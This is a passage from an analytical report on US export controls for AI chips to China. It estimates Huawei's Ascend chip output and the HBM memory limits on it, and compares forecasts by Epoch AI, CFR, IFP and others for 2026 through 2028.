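Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, had already proposed basing chip export limits on China's own capability. In his August 2025 letter to Lutnick, he objected to basing them on American technology, for instance by selling China the fourth-best chip. He suggested a "rolling technical threshold" that would let Nvidia sell chips no more than marginally better than the best that China produced itself "at a commercially relevant scale". The intelligence agencies would assess China's capability each year, and BIS would set limits on processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. A second limit would cap China's total computing power, from domestic and imported chips combined, at 10% of America's.

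Under this scheme, a higher estimate of Huawei's output would allow Nvidia to sell better chips but fewer of them. Proof that SMIC could mass-produce the 910C would raise the quality limit, and each 910C it made would use up part of the 10% quota. Officials would also have to determine where a chip's parts came from. If most 910Cs contained TSMC dies, the 910C would not count as something China could make, and the limit would drop to a weaker chip. The H200 has twice the 950's rating, which is hard to call a marginal improvement. By McGuire's figures, three million H200s represent 9% of all the computing power Nvidia would produce in 2026, so they alone would have nearly used up the quota.

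In August Moolenaar relied on Commerce's projection of 200,000 Ascend chips. By December the White House was reportedly using an estimate for the following year that was more than ten times as high. In his second letter, Moolenaar asked Lutnick for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026. He raised the objection about the number of chips in a CloudMatrix and argued that total computing power was what counted. Citing the TechInsights teardowns, he wrote that the 910C was a poor guide to Chinese manufacturing and that it was "far from clear" that China could make the chip at scale, or at all, without foreign parts.

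The teardowns are good reason to doubt the White House estimate, but another of his points is much weaker. He wrote that in July Huawei had announced the 910D, an SMIC-made chip less capable than the 910C, and he treated this as a tacit admission of failure. His source was an article on the financial site AInvest, and the roadmap Huawei presented in September does not include a 910D.

### Selling chips and controlling the means to make them

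Whether to sell Nvidia's chips to China is a separate decision from whether to make it harder for China to build its own. Someone who wants Chinese companies to depend on American chips also has good reason to deny CXMT the equipment for making HBM. SemiAnalysis concentrated on the second decision. Its founder, Dylan Patel, complained in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that loopholes still let suppliers sell leading-edge equipment to SMIC and CXMT, and said Huawei would be able to increase production unless Washington improved its strategy. According to Wccftech, Beijing was pressing for looser controls on the HBM tools that CXMT lacked.

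If memory is what limits Huawei, restricting these tools is the most effective way to apply pressure, and a logic-only estimate won't show this. Each H200 sold to China also partly relieves the shortage that the memory controls create, because it contains HBM3E, which the US bars from export to China as a separate product.

The CSIS paper on localisation also argues against tighter equipment controls. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, and they supply about 40% of its etching and thin-film deposition equipment. However, the paper says these gains probably reflect sales of tools for making older kinds of chips. That makes them weak evidence that Chinese tools can replace American ones in making HBM or 7nm-class dies.

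The administration loosened the controls on chips and left the gap around CXMT open. In June 2026 Reuters reported that Commerce had held off adding CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then, Commerce had not listed any Chinese companies since October. Leaving CXMT free to buy American tools is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping China dependent.

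### Policy up to December 2026

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the H200 decision into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews applications individually for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2026) thought these limits were narrowly tailored to the H200 and a similar AMD chip. The rule also requires an outside laboratory to test the chips, and it caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The performance and volume limits depend on American products and sales, so the rule did not adopt Moolenaar's threshold. The United States also collects a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the country on their way from Taiwan to China.

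On 14 July 2026 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that H200 shipments to China had begun but that "very few" had been sent, although Commerce had approved licences worth roughly $10 billion, according to Legis1. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November Nvidia reported quarterly sales of $2.4 billion under the licences and said it was no longer shipping. Around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If Beijing lets them in, they will add as much computing speed as 1.2 million Ascend 950s.

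Beijing's refusal weakens the arguments of both sides. Nvidia cannot keep China dependent on chips that Beijing rejects. McGuire had called the earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, but Beijing then restricted the better chip too. Beijing may still be holding out for Blackwell, but it now seems at least as likely that it wants to protect Huawei's market.

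Chinese companies had other ways to get Nvidia's computing power, which Washington moved to limit in November. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. Chinese firms could also rent chips in foreign data centres. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to supply chips for a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of TPP (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), or about 750 H200s. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written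 the rule.

The part of it that bears directly on Huawei's production tightens the checks that foreign foundries and packaging firms must make on chip designers. This should make it harder for Huawei to repeat its purchase of TSMC dies through Sophgo. The new data-centre control does not cover HBM. Congress may go further on equipment. McGuire wrote on 5 December, in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that Congress was likely to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. He thought it was also likely to pass the AI Overwatch Act by then, which would keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months.

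Commerce does not appear to have published a newer estimate of Huawei's output than the 200,000 chips it gave for 2025. Rhodium Group found that the number still matters to the choice between selling chips to China and restricting them. It projected how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use under two scenarios. In the first, Chinese firms can rent chips through American cloud companies. In the second, the United States enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

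| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls more than triple the American lead if Chinese factories perform poorly, but increase it much less if they perform well. The White House therefore had good reason to ask how many chips Huawei could make. Making as many as it reportedly estimated would have required far more memory than anyone had publicly accounted for.

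## What 2026 production showed, and the forecasts to 2028

Huawei has not published its 2026 output, so the estimates are still based on the supply of parts. But the Ascend 950 chips it began selling that year need less of SMIC's capacity than the 910C did, and one version probably needs no HBM.

### The 950's dies and memory

The 950's dies are about 400 mm², compared with 665 mm² for the 910C's. If 20% of the 910C's dies work, as CSIS's source said, the simple yield formula gives a yield of about 38% for the 950's. A wafer also has room for about 143 of the smaller dies after losses at the edge, compared with 80 of the larger ones. SMIC would therefore get about 54 good dies from each wafer instead of 16.

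The gain in computing power is smaller because a 950 is slower than a 910C. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their rated 8-bit speed (16-bit for the 910C) by that of Nvidia's H100. A 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100 and a 910C as 0.79. A wafer of 950 dies yields about 14 H100-equivalents before packaging losses, and a wafer of 910C dies about 6. The 950 figure may be too high because new processes often start with more defects, and SMIC makes the 950PR on N+3, a newer version of its 7nm-class process, according to Tom's Hardware.

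The 950PR, which probably uses something like LPDDR, has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth. Patel and colleagues had judged such memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei partly addressed that objection by selling the chip for prefill, where bandwidth matters less. Nvidia's similar RTX Pro 6000 has the same 4-bit speed and bandwidth as the 950PR and also lacks HBM.

The 950DT needs four stacks of HBM, half as many as the 910C. Huawei lists 96 GB and 144 GB versions with the same bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes that all the 2026 chips are the 96 GB version, with eight-die stacks, because CXMT is more likely to be able to make those than twelve-die stacks.

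### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Epoch AI estimates production by matching each kind of memory to the chip that can use it. The last column applies its conversion to each row:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR-like | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM left from 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
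| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **880,000** |

The same model estimates Nvidia's output for the year at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's share is just under 4%, and would reach only 6% at the extremes of the model's confidence intervals. The H100-equivalents are based on rated speeds, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

The supply of logic dies should not have prevented this. With 54 good dies per wafer and a 75% packaging yield, the 950s would need about 4,400 wafers a month. If SMIC also had to make every die for the 910Cs, at 16 per wafer, it would need another 6,000 wafers a month. The total is about a sixth of the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2026.

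The 1.5 million total matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. The match is weaker support than it seems, because half of the total is the 950PR, and the 750,000 for that chip is a production target reported by Tom's Hardware, not a result of the memory model. The same article dates the chip's samples to January and the start of full-scale shipments to the second half of the year, whereas Epoch AI dates volume production to the start of the year. If the later date is right, Huawei had about six months to ship the 750,000 chips.

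The 910C figure depends on Huawei's share of the 2024 stockpile of foreign HBM. If that share were 70% instead of the assumed 80%, Huawei could make 130,000 fewer 910Cs. In the model, the stockpile runs out in 2026 either way, so Huawei can't repeat this production in 2027. The 910Cs account for almost 40% of Huawei's 2026 computing power output, which it will have to replace in 2027 before its output can grow.

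The estimate for Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. CXMT was expanding its HBM lines throughout 2026, and Epoch AI assumes they reached the forecast capacity only in December. It also assumes a five-month lag before a memory wafer becomes part of a finished chip. Without these two assumptions, Chinese HBM would have supported nearly a million 950DTs, four times the estimate.

Huawei may not be able to build even 240,000 chips, which would need 960,000 working HBM stacks before any packaging losses. In late November, Downing found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

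### How the earlier forecasts compare

The forecasts made in late 2025 ranged from a few hundred thousand chips to a few million, partly because they counted different things. Here they are in H100-equivalents, taking the White House's "few million" as three million:

| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei's output | What it counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | Chips with Chinese HBM | 0.20–0.24 million |
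| CFR, median case | 1 million chips | Half 910Cs, half 950s | 0.65 million |
| White House, as reported | "A few million" 910Cs | Basis unpublished | 2.4 million |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | Chips with any kind of memory | 0.88 million |

Patel and colleagues were close to Epoch AI on Chinese HBM. They expected CXMT to make 2 million stacks, about twice what the 240,000 950DTs require. Their overall forecast looks badly wrong because they missed the leftover stockpile and Huawei's willingness to sell a chip without HBM. The White House figure is still far too high on this evidence. CFR's median was too low in both chips and computing power, but its high case of two million chips was too high by a third.

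The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published another widely used estimate in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). It projected that Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or 1–2% of the 6.89 million that American companies would produce. The B300 is Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip. IFP counts about five 910Cs as one B300, so its range equals about 310,000–800,000 910Cs.

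IFP took the low end of that range from SemiAnalysis's forecast and the high end from Bloomberg's report of Huawei's plans, and did not model the range independently. IFP also calculated that Chinese HBM would be enough for 275,000 910Cs, the middle of SemiAnalysis's range. Citing IFP and SemiAnalysis as two separate estimates therefore counts some of the same evidence twice.

The range remained in use after Huawei's product line changed. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, quoted it to senators in June 2026, three months after the 950PR went on sale, while arguing for tighter export controls (Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips come to roughly 220,000 B300-equivalents at IFP's conversion rate, if a 950 is rated at about two-thirds of a 910C. That is well above the top of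 the range but only about 3% of American production, so Feith's argument about the size of the American lead still holds.

### Prices, schedules and Korean memory

Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for a 950DT card in September 2026. Reuters reported that the price had risen 20–50% in two months, depending on the contract. Its sources blamed the cost of HBM, which Chinese chipmakers were increasingly buying on the grey market at several times the price paid elsewhere.

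The price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. The 950DT has the same logic dies but cost three times as much. Memory is the main difference between them, so the prices are good evidence that HBM was scarce. The rise in the 950PR's price is harder to interpret because ordinary DRAM had also become expensive, and Tom's Hardware attributed an earlier increase of about 20% to demand from Chinese cloud companies after the AI company DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Ascend chips.

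Epoch AI had assumed a 950DT would cost about $20,000. At that price, it would match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, one of the better results for Huawei. At $37,000, it offers only about half as much per dollar as the B300.

Huawei moved its schedule forward. The 960DT, the version of the 960 for training and decode, is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Huawei also said in September that systems built from the 950 were in commercial use and that it had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs of all kinds, up from about 300 a year before. If the extra 700 were all of the older 384-chip type, they would hold up to 270,000 chips. That is compatible with Epoch AI's total but can't confirm it, because Huawei also sells chips in ordinary servers and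 its newer systems vary in size.

An early launch does not mean large volumes, and the 960DT will use more memory per chip. In November The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers the chip would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and had asked some of them to find it themselves (Stan, 2026, *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*). Both Korean companies said they complied with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. The report relied on anonymous sources and gave no quantities, so it is little help in estimating how many chips smuggled memory could support. Still, the reported request suggests that Huawei does not have enough Chinese HBM for its flagship.

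A Shenzhen broker said in late 2026 that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The new price is about $110–170 per gigabyte, assuming stacks of 24 or 36 GB. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling converts suspected intermediaries' revenue into memory at $15 per gigabyte, which fits the broker's figure for 2025. If prices were already rising steeply during the year, the same revenue would have bought much less memory, and the estimate of 80,000 950DTs would be too high.

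Huawei is also designing its own HBM. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will present a paper in February 2027 at ISSCC, a leading chip design conference. The design has a 4,096-bit connection to the processor, twice the width of the current HBM4 standard, which would let it move more data even if each pin is slow. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) had already predicted that Huawei and CXMT would use custom HBM to make up for their lower bandwidth.

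Huawei's design could be difficult to make in quantity. It bonds five layers as whole wafers, so the manufacturer can't discard bad dies before stacking them. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, 59% of the stacks will have five good layers. At 70%, only 17% will. Spare circuits can make some of the rest usable.

### CXMT's expansion

Huawei's output after 2026 depends largely on how quickly CXMT expands HBM production. Wang and colleagues forecast its capacity at the end of each year:

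| Year-end | HBM wafers a month | All DRAM wafers a month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

CXMT has the factories to make more HBM, but it would have to turn down more profitable business. Ordinary DRAM currently earns higher margins than its HBM and provides more than three times as many bits per wafer. The prospectus for CXMT's share offering allocates 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) to production upgrades and research without mentioning HBM. Wang and colleagues' forecast of 100,000 wafers assumes that the Chinese government will press CXMT to make more HBM. The forecast therefore depends more on politics than on engineering, though such pressure is plausible because CXMT is strategically important and has large state shareholders.

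Yield is the other difficulty. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work and that 70% of those survive stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25%. They expect lower yields with stacks of twelve. But raising the overall yield to 50% would double the supply without more wafers.

### The forecasts for 2028

Epoch AI combines this expansion with better yields and assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also includes a smaller supplier, XMC, and assumes that XMC produces a tenth as much as CXMT. It estimates that this HBM would be enough for Huawei to make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's production. That is eight times what Chinese HBM supports in 2026, but only slightly more than Huawei's total 2026 output from all sources.

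The 1% forecast excludes chips without HBM, which make up half of the 2026 total. Epoch AI saw no sign in the roadmap that Huawei would make more of these chips after the 950PR. But according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), the specifications published in September list the 960PR with 192 GB of memory at 2.4 TB/s, a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, so it also appears to lack HBM. Making a million 960PRs in 2028 would double the forecast to about 2% of Nvidia's output.

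CFR's cases for 2027 are more optimistic than Epoch AI's forecast, even though CFR's paper argues that Huawei can't catch up. Its median case of two million 950s would equal about one million H100-equivalents, a level Epoch AI forecasts for 2028. Its high case of four million 950s would equal about two million H100-equivalents. CFR did not say where the memory for the chips would come from.

Epoch AI tests how much smuggling could matter by supposing that Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's output would then rise to 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte. At the Shenzhen broker's price, it would cost roughly $300–440 billion.

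It would also run into the logic limit. Eleven million H100-equivalents is about 11 million Ascend 960s. If each needs four dies of the 950's size, SMIC would have to process about 90,000 wafers a month at the defect rate and packaging yield used above. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's total advanced capacity to be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. Epoch AI assumes memory remains the binding limit through 2028, and says its figures would be upper bounds if logic or packaging ran short first. That assumption is safe for one million H100-equivalents but looks doubtful for 11 million.

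### Why chip performance becomes the main constraint

More memory will help Huawei less than it might, because Nvidia will be getting more computing power out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI divides the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM into two parts:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
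| Overall lead | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The memory gap shrinks to less than a sixth of its size, but the overall gap only halves, partly because of Huawei's own designs. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 96 GB 950DT but has three times the memory, so it does a third less computing per gigabyte. Nvidia is increasing computing per gigabyte with Rubin Ultra, the chip that Epoch AI expects to dominate Nvidia's 2028 output.

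Rubin Ultra's memory is also one of the weaker points in the forecast. Reports range from 192 GB to 1 TB, and Epoch AI uses 256 GB. A chip with much more memory would narrow Nvidia's lead per gigabyte. The comparison also looks better for Huawei in memory bandwidth, which often limits decode, with Huawei's output rising from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Huawei could add more logic per gigabyte of memory, but that would use more of SMIC's wafers and make packages harder to assemble. For example, Huawei originally promised that the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would have four times the 950's speed, and now lists it at 3.6 PFLOPS at 8 bits, according to ServerNews. If speed grows in line with transistor count, and the new process fits only the expected 20% more transistors into the same area, the 970 needs about 2,400 mm² of silicon, three times as much as the 950. That is six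 dies of the 950's size, or three near the largest a lithography machine can print.

Larger dies would bring back the yield losses that Huawei avoided with the 950, and a package with more dies has more places to fail. If a two-die package succeeds 75% of the time and each additional pair of dies carries the same risk, a six-die package will succeed only 42% of the time. Each failure would also waste up to 288 GB of scarce memory. Better 4-bit arithmetic is a cheaper way to raise performance, and Huawei appears to be taking this approach. It raised the 970's planned 4-bit speed from 8 to 14 PFLOPS, slightly above the B300's 13.5, while reducing the planned 8-bit speed. The benefit depends on how much of their work Chinese developers can do at 4 bits.

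Stacking logic dies would fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei plans to use this technique, which it calls LogicFolding, in phone chips first and does not expect to bring it to Ascend until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic in 2028, on a process with far denser transistors.

Epoch AI offers only a rough calculation for 2030. It assumes that China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, well above one outside estimate of 1.4 million, and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, whose specifications Epoch AI had to guess. It guessed 384 GB of memory, which matches what Huawei has since announced. The planned 8-bit speed of 7.2 PFLOPS is about 10% below the trend Epoch AI assumed.
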